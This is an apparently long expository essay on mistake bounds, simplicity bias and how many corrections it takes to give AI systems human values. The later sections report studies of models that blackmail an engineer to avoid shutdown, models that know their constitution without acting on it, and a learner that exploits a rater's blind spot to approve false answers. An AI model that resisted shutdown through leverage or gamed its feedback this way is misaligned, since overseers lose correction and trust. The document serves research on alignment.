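To apply a mistake bound to a neural network, we need to know the target's prior weight, which is its weight before any correction. Nobody sets these prior weights explicitly, but random parameters supply a natural candidate. Training usually starts from random parameters, and a network with random parameters already computes some function. Let P(f) be the probability that this function is f. P(f) is the total probability of all the parameter settings that compute f. This is the same pooled weight that gave the billion-parameter network a bound of 1,000 mistakes when one setting in 2^1000 computed the target.

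### Random networks with seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimates P(f) by drawing up to ten billion random parameter settings and counting how often each function appears. This works only if the same function turns up repeatedly, so the paper uses a very small problem. Its network takes seven binary inputs, passes them through two layers of 40 units and outputs a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38), nearly all of which the network can compute.

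Some functions appeared very often in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, the number of functions. Drawing the parameters from other distributions hardly changed this curve. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show only the first ten or so.

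By this formula, log₂(1/w) is about 6.5 for the most common function, 26 for the millionth and 134 for the rarest. Equal weights would give 128 for every function. The bias therefore improves the guarantee enormously for a few functions and worsens it by at most 6.5 mistakes for the rest. (A bound of 134 is useless here anyway, since a learner that remembers its corrections cannot make more than 128 mistakes on 128 inputs.)

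Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and estimated its complexity from how well the string compresses. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The researchers also found this pattern in a four-layer image network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

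*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) offers an intuitive reason, based on the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. The parameters must satisfy conditions to compute a particular function, and complex functions typically require more of them, which leaves a smaller volume of suitable parameters.

### Simple functions that are still improbable

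A more general result links probability to complexity. Suppose we feed random inputs into a fixed, simple map that has many more inputs than outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper bound on the probability of each output x, which Valle Pérez and colleagues write as

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b).

K̃ is a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. For a network, the map's random inputs are the parameters, and its output is the function the network computes with them.

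The proof gives each output x a code word of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, where P(x) is the probability of x. Anyone who knows the map can work out these probabilities by running it on every input. The map and the code word together describe x, so a probable output has a short description. If x has no short description, P(x) must therefore be small.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a simple function can still be unlikely. A universal machine fed random coin flips produces any simple output fairly often, but a network with a fixed architecture cannot run arbitrary programs. For example, one line of code can check whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, but no setting of a perceptron's parameters can, so this simple function has a probability of zero.

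Milder cases are common. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two folded shapes of a short RNA molecule. The shapes have the same estimated complexity, but a random sequence is about 560 times as likely to fold into one as into the other, because the rarer shape requires several isolated bonds that are hard to form. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) notes that complexity and probability are largely unrelated for outputs of this kind.

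Such outputs must be rare overall. Dingle and colleagues show that those at least Δ bits below the upper bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is 0.2 per cent. This limits how often a random network computes such a function, but a developer's target could still be one.

To guarantee at most a given number of mistakes, the bound log₂(1/w) needs a lower limit on w, but the inequality gives only an upper limit. It implies that a complex function has a weak guarantee, but not that learning the function takes many mistakes. The inequality also allows a simple function to have a weak guarantee.

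### Weakening the bias

Networks could favour simple functions but generalise well for some other reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simplicity. They again used seven binary inputs, but with ten layers of 40 units and tanh activations, which make random networks more erratic when the starting parameters are larger. They trained each network from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested on the other 64.

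With small starting parameters, P(f) was roughly proportional to 2^(−K). The number of functions of complexity K grows like 2^K, so every level of complexity had about the same total probability. With starting parameters eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that a random network nearly always computed one of them.

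Even a slightly weaker preference for short descriptions would shift the total probability towards functions with longer ones. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a function with K = 100 would be 2^81 times less probable than one with K = 10, but all the functions with K = 100 together would be 512 times as probable as all those with K = 10.

After training, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with larger networks on two standard image collections, using 1,000 training images from one and 5,000 from the other.

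These errors were measured, so very complex targets did lead to more mistakes here. A nearly random function is hard to learn because, as in the earlier example with ten unrelated inputs, its output on one input gives almost no information about its output on the next. A complex target whose outputs are strongly related may not be as hard to learn.

### Whether gradient descent follows these probabilities

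Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, rather than by drawing parameters until some setting fits the data. The difference matters because a learner that draws hypotheses in proportion to their weight makes at most ln(1/w) mistakes in expectation, where w is the target's prior weight, while one that searches for the single best hypothesis may make about 1/w.

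Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared gradient descent with random drawing. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images, until it made no training errors. They then recorded how it labelled 100 new images, and counted each of the about 10^30 possible labellings as a separate function. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts. Almost no random setting would fit 10,000 images, so in place of random drawing they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an infinitely wide random network.

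The two methods mostly found the same functions. For each method, a few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the results, and a labelling's frequencies under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average error on new images was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random drawing. The agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for other optimisers, image networks and a network that classified film reviews.

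Suppose developers retrain from a new random start after each mistake, the inputs don't depend on which function training produces, and training is never more than ten times as likely as random drawing to produce a function that errs on the next input. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 10 ln(1/w), which is ten times the bound for random drawing but still logarithmic in 1/w.

However, the experiment does not establish that condition. About 2.3 per cent of the training runs ended on functions that never appeared among the million random samples, so the ratio is unknown for those functions. Mingard and colleagues only conjectured that the agreement extends to very improbable functions. Developers also usually continue training from the current parameters rather than start afresh.

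Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a much larger difference in networks of finite width. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each +1 or −1, and sorted images into ten categories. To estimate how well a typical parameter setting that fits the training data performs, they used a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The walk can reach settings that random drawing would never find. The table gives the accuracy on new images for their basic network.

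| Training images | Digits: typical random setting | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random setting | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds unusually good solutions, so P(f) is a poor guide to what it will learn. The gap narrowed in most of the comparisons as the data grew, but corrections often resemble the 30-image case, because a developer may have only a few dozen examples of a particular failure. On these tasks the extra bias of gradient descent helped, and a bound based on P(f) would have been too pessimistic. These results don't show whether that bias also helps with the behaviour that developers want from an AI system.

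Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that real training probably doesn't sample parameters exactly in proportion to their probability given the data. They defend the weaker claim that training picks out whole regions of good solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

### The λ log n trade-off

A language model outputs probabilities, which change continuously with its parameters, so the chance of drawing any one exact function is essentially zero. Mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with this by allowing a margin of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ. The volume of parameter settings that are near a solution and have a loss within ε of its loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. A smaller λ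 means that more settings give nearly the same result.

If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, they form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Each parameter that affects the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and one that has no effect adds nothing.

The earlier argument about pooling hypotheses that behave alike now gives the cost of a solution. The settings within ε of its loss have a combined weight of about ε^λ, which costs λ ln(1/ε). Using them in place of the exact solution adds at most ε to the loss on each of n data points, or nε in total. A tolerance proportional to 1/n gives the best balance, so a solution with average loss ℓ has a total cost of about

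nℓ + λ ln n,

plus smaller terms. The units are nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Under Bayesian learning, where the learner weights each parameter setting by how well it fits, the solution with the lowest total has the most probability. Every doubling of the data adds λ bits, because more data justify greater precision.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 500, an accurate one has λ = 1,500, and the simple solution's average loss is 0.01 nats higher. The loss they share cancels out when we compare them.

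| Data points, n | Simple: extra loss | Simple: λ ln n | Simple: total | Accurate: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,756 | 6,756 | 17,269 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 6,908 | 16,908 | 20,723 |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 7,254 | 27,254 | 21,763 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 8,059 | 108,059 | 24,177 |

The simple solution is favoured until n reaches about 1.42 million. The change is abrupt because, near that point, another thousand examples shift the odds by a factor of roughly 10,000.

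Only examples on which the two solutions differ are informative, because only they contribute to the extra loss. If the simple solution loses one extra nat on each of these, an average extra loss of 0.01 nats means that they make up one example in a hundred, and the switch comes after about 14,200 informative examples. If they made up one in 10,000, the switch would take about 191 million examples, of which 19,100 would be informative. If developers collected more of them until they made up half of the data, about 19,800 examples would be enough, half of them informative. This assumes that λ stays the same, though it can change with the data. The number of informative examples needed varies only by a factor of two, while the total amount of data varies by a factor of nearly 10,000.

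Under Bayesian learning, the accurate solution's complexity actually delays it, so the comparison is more than an upper bound. A long delay requires both a large λ and a much simpler rival whose errors are rare or mild. With the same λs, a rival that lost one nat on every example would fall behind after about 9,100 examples.

### The application to alignment

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this trade-off to AI alignment, where the simple solution is misaligned and the accurate one is aligned. A model with limited data may settle on the simpler behaviour even if aligned behaviour is the unique best fit to the training data. They consider this a realistic risk because human values may involve many exceptions and subtle moral distinctions, which allow shortcuts that satisfy most of the training data. They add that developers often compress models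 to run them on phones or robots, and that compression also tends to trade accuracy for simplicity.

The argument depends on the aligned solution having the larger λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not measure it. They also acknowledge that gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and that the parameters it finds need not be the most probable.

They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that real training can follow the same pattern. In it, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to solve regression problems. Training first approached a solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, which supports the predicted order. But the simple solution was a general method, while the complex one memorised the training tasks. Developers would normally prefer the general method, so the example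 does not suggest that simplicity usually works against them.

The theory also implies that enough data will favour the accurate solution if the simple one has a higher loss. If the simple solution fits the feedback equally well, its advantage grows with ln n, so more of the same feedback will not remove it.

### λ and program length

The term λ log n can be read as a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a code that gives a function a shorter code word if more of the parameter space comes close to computing it. The resulting two-part MDL description of the data is longer than the ideal code by λ log n minus a much smaller term, up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can represent their source exactly.

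This code is specific to one architecture, just as K is specific to one universal machine. How λ relates to the length of an ordinary program is less clear. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches a relation for Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, by letting their instructions vary continuously. It measures a program's length by the number of states and symbols the machine uses.

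*Programs as Singularities* (2025) shows that λ also depends on a program's internal structure. If a machine corrects errors that occur while it runs, small changes to its instructions have little effect, which gives an upper bound on λ. Error correction normally takes extra instructions, so a longer program may well have a smaller λ than a short, fragile one. A bias towards small λ could therefore favour robust behaviour over behaviour that is short to describe.

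### Measurements on language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested their theory on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed each model until its loss rose by a set amount, and found that models with larger estimates of λ were harder to compress. When they compressed by storing each parameter with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the agreement is mainly a check on the estimates.

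Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random starting parameters would behave almost identically to a trained language model (within 0.01 nats on average). For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, their estimate is about one in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. This is more than twice the roughly 500 million bits needed to store the parameters at 16 bits each. Their method tends to underestimate the volume of parameter settings that behave similarly, so the true number of bits may be much lower. They also found that this volume shrinks during training, and that networks which overfit their data occupy smaller volumes than networks which generalise well.

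A mistake bound of 1.2 billion is useless. It also covers everything the model has learned about language, most of which developers do not want to correct.

Some evidence suggests that the bias grows with scale. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, on pairs of possible continuations that differed in complexity. The large model chose the simpler continuation more consistently than the smaller ones.

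The direction of the bias therefore seems to carry over from small networks to large ones, but the measured values do not. Nobody can count the functions of a language model as Valle Pérez and colleagues counted those of seven inputs. Mingard and colleagues (2025) suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still describes the link between simplicity and generalisation as a conjecture, with proofs mostly for restricted cases. It also reports that adding a penalty on complexity improved generalisation in tasks ranging from text classification to reinforcement learning, so the built-in bias was apparently weaker than ideal for those tasks.

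All these estimates of weight start from random parameters, but a developer correcting a language model starts from a pretrained one. The relevant weight is then the target's share among the functions that further training could easily reach, which may be far larger than its share among random networks.

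## How long a description of human values is

The weight a pretrained model gives to the behaviour its developers want is hard to measure, but one can instead estimate how many bits it would take to describe that behaviour. The best-known answer for human values as a whole is that describing them would take a great many bits. In the essay *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences), the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in reliable detail.

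### The complexity-of-value thesis

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have no short description. Its fullest statement, Arbital's *Complexity of value*, concerns an AI that must act well without learning anything more from people after its designers finish it. Such an AI's goals would have to contain a large amount of data, and any goal simple enough to write in a few lines would lead to bad results.

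The argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace and adventure. Happiness alone can't replace the list, even though giving people a little more freedom can make them a little happier. A very powerful system that cared only about happiness could create more of it by producing a huge number of brains and fixing each at maximum happiness than by giving people freedom.

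Suppose someone tries to teach an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a simulation. Judging one proposal doesn't settle whether the next is acceptable, because the preferences involved are separate facts that no simple rule generates.

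Arbital also gives a reason to doubt that a clever principle could shorten the list: most long strings don't compress. By the Kraft inequality, at most one 1,000-byte string in 2^80 has a program of 990 bytes or fewer. This is weak evidence about values, because the calculation applies to random strings, whereas human values came from evolution and culture, which produce many regularities. The article acknowledges that there is no general proof that every attempt at a simple principle must fail.

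The thesis usually comes with a claim about fragility, that leaving out one component can spoil the result. If a complete specification takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them may achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. For example, it might get everything about a good life right except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI and rationality discussion site LessWrong, compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to your friend.

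*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Let U be the correct measure of how good an outcome is, and suppose an AI maximises U + W, where W is an error that always lies between 0 and 1. The outcome it chooses scores at most one unit lower on U than the best possible outcome, since W can't make up a larger difference. If one unit is a small amount of U, the result is still good. Leaving consciousness out of the definition is a much larger error, even if the missing part is only a few bytes long. A commenter adds that a forgotten value may still appear as a by-product, as the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it.

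A long description makes the mistake bound large, but it does not by itself make the number of mistakes large, as we saw with the functions that are 1 at a single point. It matters more whether values consist of many separate facts. If the answers to some moral questions reveal little about the answers to others, an AI could need many corrections. Yudkowsky argues for something close to this by comparing values with factual reasoning, whose simple core is to prefer simple hypotheses and update them on the evidence. Because of that core, natural selection for finding fruit and noticing plots also produced a species that could discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that learns to act well on a few kinds of problem may fail on the next kind. This is a claim about how well corrections generalise, and experiments can test it.

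### Attempts to bound the length

The size of the human genome is a candidate for an upper limit on the length of a description of people's inborn values. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If inborn values develop from the genome, it seems they can't need a longer description than that. Much of the genome has no known connection with the brain, so the true figure could be far lower.

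A complete description of human values would have to include more than the genome, because a genome produces a person only with a cell, a womb and a great deal of chemistry. People also get many of their values from their families and cultures, and identical twins can disagree about ethics. Even if the limit from the genome were right, nobody could use it to predict what people want, because that would require simulating a human being's growth. A mistake bound of 6 billion is also hardly more useful than the bound of 16 billion for the billion-parameter network.

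The limit may be far smaller. Arbital describes a hypothetical Turing machine with about 100 states that replays entire evolutionary histories until a species similar to humanity appears, and so picks out what that species values. The instructions for a two-symbol machine of this size take about 1,700 bits. If the machine exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values is at most about 1,700 bits plus a constant, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor would learn them with about that many errors.

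Yudkowsky does not treat this machine as a counterexample to the thesis, because it would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and destroy billions of intelligent species. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the thesis has to be about descriptions that a real system could use. The same restriction applies to mistake bounds for real learners, because a real learner can't follow the predictions of a program it can't run.

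A working AI system would give a third limit. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, show that the shortest description of a task is no longer than a pretrained model plus the instructions for adapting it to the task, up to a constant. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 112 billion bits, and they found that zip compression removes about a fifth of that. So if such a model could be adapted to act exactly as people want, about 90 billion bits plus the adaptation would be enough to describe their values. Nearly all of those bits would concern subjects such as grammar, geography and programming, and developers who already have the model don't need to supply them.

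### The part a pretrained model still lacks

The main reply to the complexity thesis is that only the conditional description length matters, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot. Human writing is full of praise, blame, apology and advice, so a model that has learned to predict it may already represent what people care about. If it does, it may need only a pointer, a short description that picks out one thing the model represents. If a model has a million concepts, each equally likely to be the intended one, a pointer takes 20 bits.

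This reply is compatible with the original thesis, which Arbital restricts to goals that designers write down directly. The thesis allows for "meta" solutions, such as an AI that infers people's goals from labelled examples and asks about ambiguous cases. The disagreement is then about how long the pointer is.

Two accounts of how language models behave suggest that a description of human values could be short. Anthropic explains that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, from heroes to villains, and that later training selects one of them to be the assistant. Selecting a character should take much less information than creating one. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave widely. A small amount of further training reversed it, even when the new data was unrelated to the original bad examples. This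 makes sense if the model already contained both ways of behaving and training only had to switch between them.

However, an AI model can know what people value without acting on it. To write a convincing villain, a model has to understand right and wrong. "Do what is right" and "do what is wrong" use the same concepts, so both are short to describe for a model that understands them. This is harmless for a weighted vote, but a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time may need a correction for every rival that starts with more weight than the target, and understanding people can raise the weight of many rivals.

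The pointer may also be hard to specify. What people do, what they say they want, what they would want after careful thought and what earns a high rating all differ, and a model may represent all of them. According to Arbital, nobody knows a simple rule for getting from observations of people to their true values, or even to a good goal for an AI with a limited task. The estimate of 20 bits assumes that the intended concept is already one item on the model's list. If the nearest item is wrong in some cases, the pointer has to include corrections of unknown length for those cases.

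Selecting a whole character also brings in traits that nobody chose. Anthropic says that even the people shaping the assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality depends on countless associations in the model. So a few bits may be enough to select good behaviour in familiar situations without determining how the assistant behaves in unfamiliar ones.

### Measured lengths for benchmark tasks

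Researchers can estimate conditional description lengths for tasks with a clear score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and later training only brings it out.

They define a task as a set of inputs with their probabilities, a set of possible outputs, and a rule for scoring each answer. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read a given model's parameters, which don't count towards its length. The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

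Kolmogorov complexity is the special case in which the task is to output one particular string exactly. Task complexity is uncomputable too, so the researchers settled for upper bounds and looked for short programs in three ways:

- A program can contain training examples. It decodes them, trains the model on them, and then answers questions with the trained model. The model itself compresses the examples beforehand, so text that it finds predictable takes few bits.
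- A program can contain an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that it adds to the model. One version of this method also chooses how many parameters to use and how precisely to store each of them.
- A program can contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leave the model's parameters alone.

The length includes the Python script and any data or parameters it loads, but not the model or standard software libraries. The experiments used three open models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion.

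| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French translation | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions (IFEval) | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 50 billion | 58.4% |

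Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, and the translation score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 22.6. The 4,358-bit program is 545 bytes long. The shortest script that could have produced it takes 2,832 bits, so at most about 1,500 bits of the program concern mathematics.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest. The final improvements took many more bits. Olmo3-32B, for example, needed about 275 times as many to go from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent, and longer programs hardly improved on that. On IFEval, which checks whether replies obey rules such as "use only lowercase", the models reached their best scores with programs a little over 10 million bits long.

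Pretraining was essential, since the best program for Olmo3-7B with random parameters solved only 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems. Further training made the remaining description much shorter. For the versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B that developers had trained as assistants, programs longer than about 10,000 bits helped little more. SmolLM3 also improved, reaching 82.8 per cent in mathematics. One reason may be that this training included the training data for both benchmarks.

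These lengths are upper bounds, and nobody knows how much shorter the programs could be. They also depend on allowing errors. A program that scores 72.2 per cent gets more than a quarter of the problems wrong, and specifying the right answer to every problem might take far more bits. None of the tasks is about values. Mathematics problems have agreed answers, and a computer can check whether a text is in lowercase, but people disagree about many moral questions. The moral cases that matter most may also be too rare to affect an average score.

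### Converting bits into corrections

The table gives the bounds for weighted votes and random draws at three lengths from the experiments, assuming that an L-bit target has prior weight 2^(−L). The last column assumes that one person makes one correction a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Description length | Most mistakes for a weighted vote | Most expected mistakes for random draws | Time for one person to correct every mistake of the weighted vote |
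|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 bits | 10,000 | 6,900 | 21 working days |
| 10^6 bits | 1 million | 693,000 | 8.3 years |
| 10^7 bits | 10 million | 6.9 million | 83 years |

A company with a thousand reviewers could make even 10 million corrections in 21 working days. Finding the mistakes would take longer, because if the model is wrong once in a hundred cases, the reviewers have to check about a hundred cases for every correction.

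The conversion assumes that each correction is an accurate yes-or-no label and that the target agrees with all of them. It also assumes that the network weights behaviours by the length of these Python programs, which nobody has shown. Finally, it assumes that the network learns like a weighted vote or a random draw, because the limit on mistakes for a learner that follows a single hypothesis can be exponential in the program's length.

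The benchmark programs don't meet the condition that the target agree with every label. Over 10,000 mathematics problems, a program with a score of 72.2 per cent would get about 2,780 wrong. If the learner halves a program's weight each time it errs, the weighted majority bound is 2.41 × (4,358 + 2,780), or about 17,200 mistakes, more than the number of problems. A short program with a good average score therefore guarantees very little about the number of corrections.

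The true number of corrections could also be much lower than the table suggests. Most targets would need about as many corrections as they have bits only in something like a shattered pool. A correction can also contain more information than a yes or a no. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had 395,000 worked examples for mathematics, which compressed to about 30 million bits, or about 76 bits per example. At that rate, 13,000 examples contain about a million bits, though not all of that information would be useful.

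A behaviour with a short description may still take many examples to learn. The adapters were trained on the full set of examples, but only the adapter counts towards the program's length, so a short adapter doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough to find it. The programs that contain training examples are better evidence, because they include everything the model learned from. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which training a pretrained model on 1,000 examples made it good at following instructions.

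### A written constitution

A model that reads English can also receive a description of the intended behaviour in English. Anthropic publishes one for its models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It details the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and it plays a central part in training. The document is more than 20,000 words long, according to *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

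English averages about six characters per word, including the space, and by a common estimate each character carries about one bit of information. The constitution therefore takes roughly 120,000 bits, or one fifty-thousandth of the genome's 6 billion. If that were the mistake bound, the reviewer who issues one correction a minute would need at most about a year of work to make all the corrections. For a model that had already read the constitution in pretraining, the title could be enough to specify it, and that takes far fewer bits.

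The figure is low partly because the constitution describes how one AI system should behave, which may be simpler than everything people value. Some of the constitution also specifies whom to obey, which can settle many questions without listing the answers. Rozenshtein notes that it makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority and ranks Anthropic above the businesses that use Claude, and those businesses above their users. Yudkowsky's thesis, by contrast, is about an AI that has to get everything right without asking.

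But 120,000 bits is the length of the text, and the behaviour it describes depends on how the reader interprets it. Two models could know every sentence of the constitution and still disagree about a case it doesn't mention. The text adequately describes the intended behaviour only if the model interprets it as its authors would and acts on that interpretation.

A written description can still have a large effect on what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about a specification of the models' intended behaviour, and only then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The examples evidently fitted both sets of values, and the documents made one set more likely, which amounts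 to changing the prior in a mistake bound.

### Training on reasons and training on cases

Developers can therefore teach a model individual cases, the reasons behind them, or both. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on older Claude models. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. The table shows the rates after further training and the amount of training data in tokens (words or parts of words).

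| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

In the first two sets of data, the AI always makes the right choice. If the only feedback were yes or no to each choice, the two sets would provide the same information, so the drop from 15 to 3 per cent must come from the explanations. A mistake bound based on yes-or-no labels doesn't account for the information in the explanations.

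The advice data are the most informative about Yudkowsky's claim that values have no simple core. In training, the model only advised users about their problems, yet it behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself and could act on its own. It also did better on a broader set of automated tests than the models trained on dilemmas. What it learned in one kind of situation therefore carried over to a rather different one, at least for these problems. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

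Three million tokens is much more text than the constitution, but the behaviour doesn't necessarily have a longer description. Claude wrote the advice data from prompts based on sections of the constitution. A program that contained the constitution, the prompts and the code could in principle regenerate the data if it had access to the model. That program might be about as long as the constitution, so the amount of training a network needs can be far greater than the description length of what it learns.

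Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not written to resemble the blackmail test. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned to do more than recite it.

Even after this training, models could know the constitution without adopting it. They gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap remained in the later model Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

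Training on cases close to a test can also improve the test score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

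Later experience at Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a correction affects only the context in which it was given, developers have to repeat it in every other context where the model goes wrong. The number of corrections then depends mainly on the number of such contexts, even if the intended behaviour can be described in a text as short as the constitution.

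## When feedback also fits a simpler target than the intended one

A learner that stays within its mistake bound ends up agreeing with whatever produces the feedback, which may not match the intended behaviour. If people make errors in their feedback, the learner may learn to predict those errors too. Even accurate feedback can fit a simpler rule than the intended one, if the two rules agree on every case people check.

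### A rater who never opens the citations

Suppose a rater marks medical answers as correct or incorrect. The rater is careful except with answers that cite a well-known journal, which the rater always marks correct without opening the article. Under one hypothesis, an answer counts as correct if it is true, and under a rival hypothesis, it counts as correct if this rater would mark it correct. The two differ only on false answers that cite a well-known journal, say 2 per cent of all answers.

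If the truthful hypothesis takes 300 bits to describe and the rater-predicting one takes 340, because it must also specify the blind spot, a simplicity prior favours the truthful hypothesis by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. With β = 0, the first disputed answer still eliminates the truthful hypothesis. With β = 1/2, each disputed answer halves its weight for as long as it decides the vote, so 40 disputed answers cancel its advantage, and that many occur within about 2,000 answers. The mistake bound holds in both cases. With β = 0, the learner disagrees with the rater at most 340 times, and it learns to approve of false answers with good citations.

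Random slips do much less harm. Suppose the rater has no blind spot but clicks the wrong button in 200 cases out of 10,000. A hypothesis that fits these slips has to list them, which takes about 1,400 bits, or seven per slip. With β = 1/2, each slip reduces the truthful hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of two, or one bit, so the longer hypothesis never reaches the same weight. The blind spot, by contrast, takes 40 bits to describe, and that description covers every later error of the same kind.

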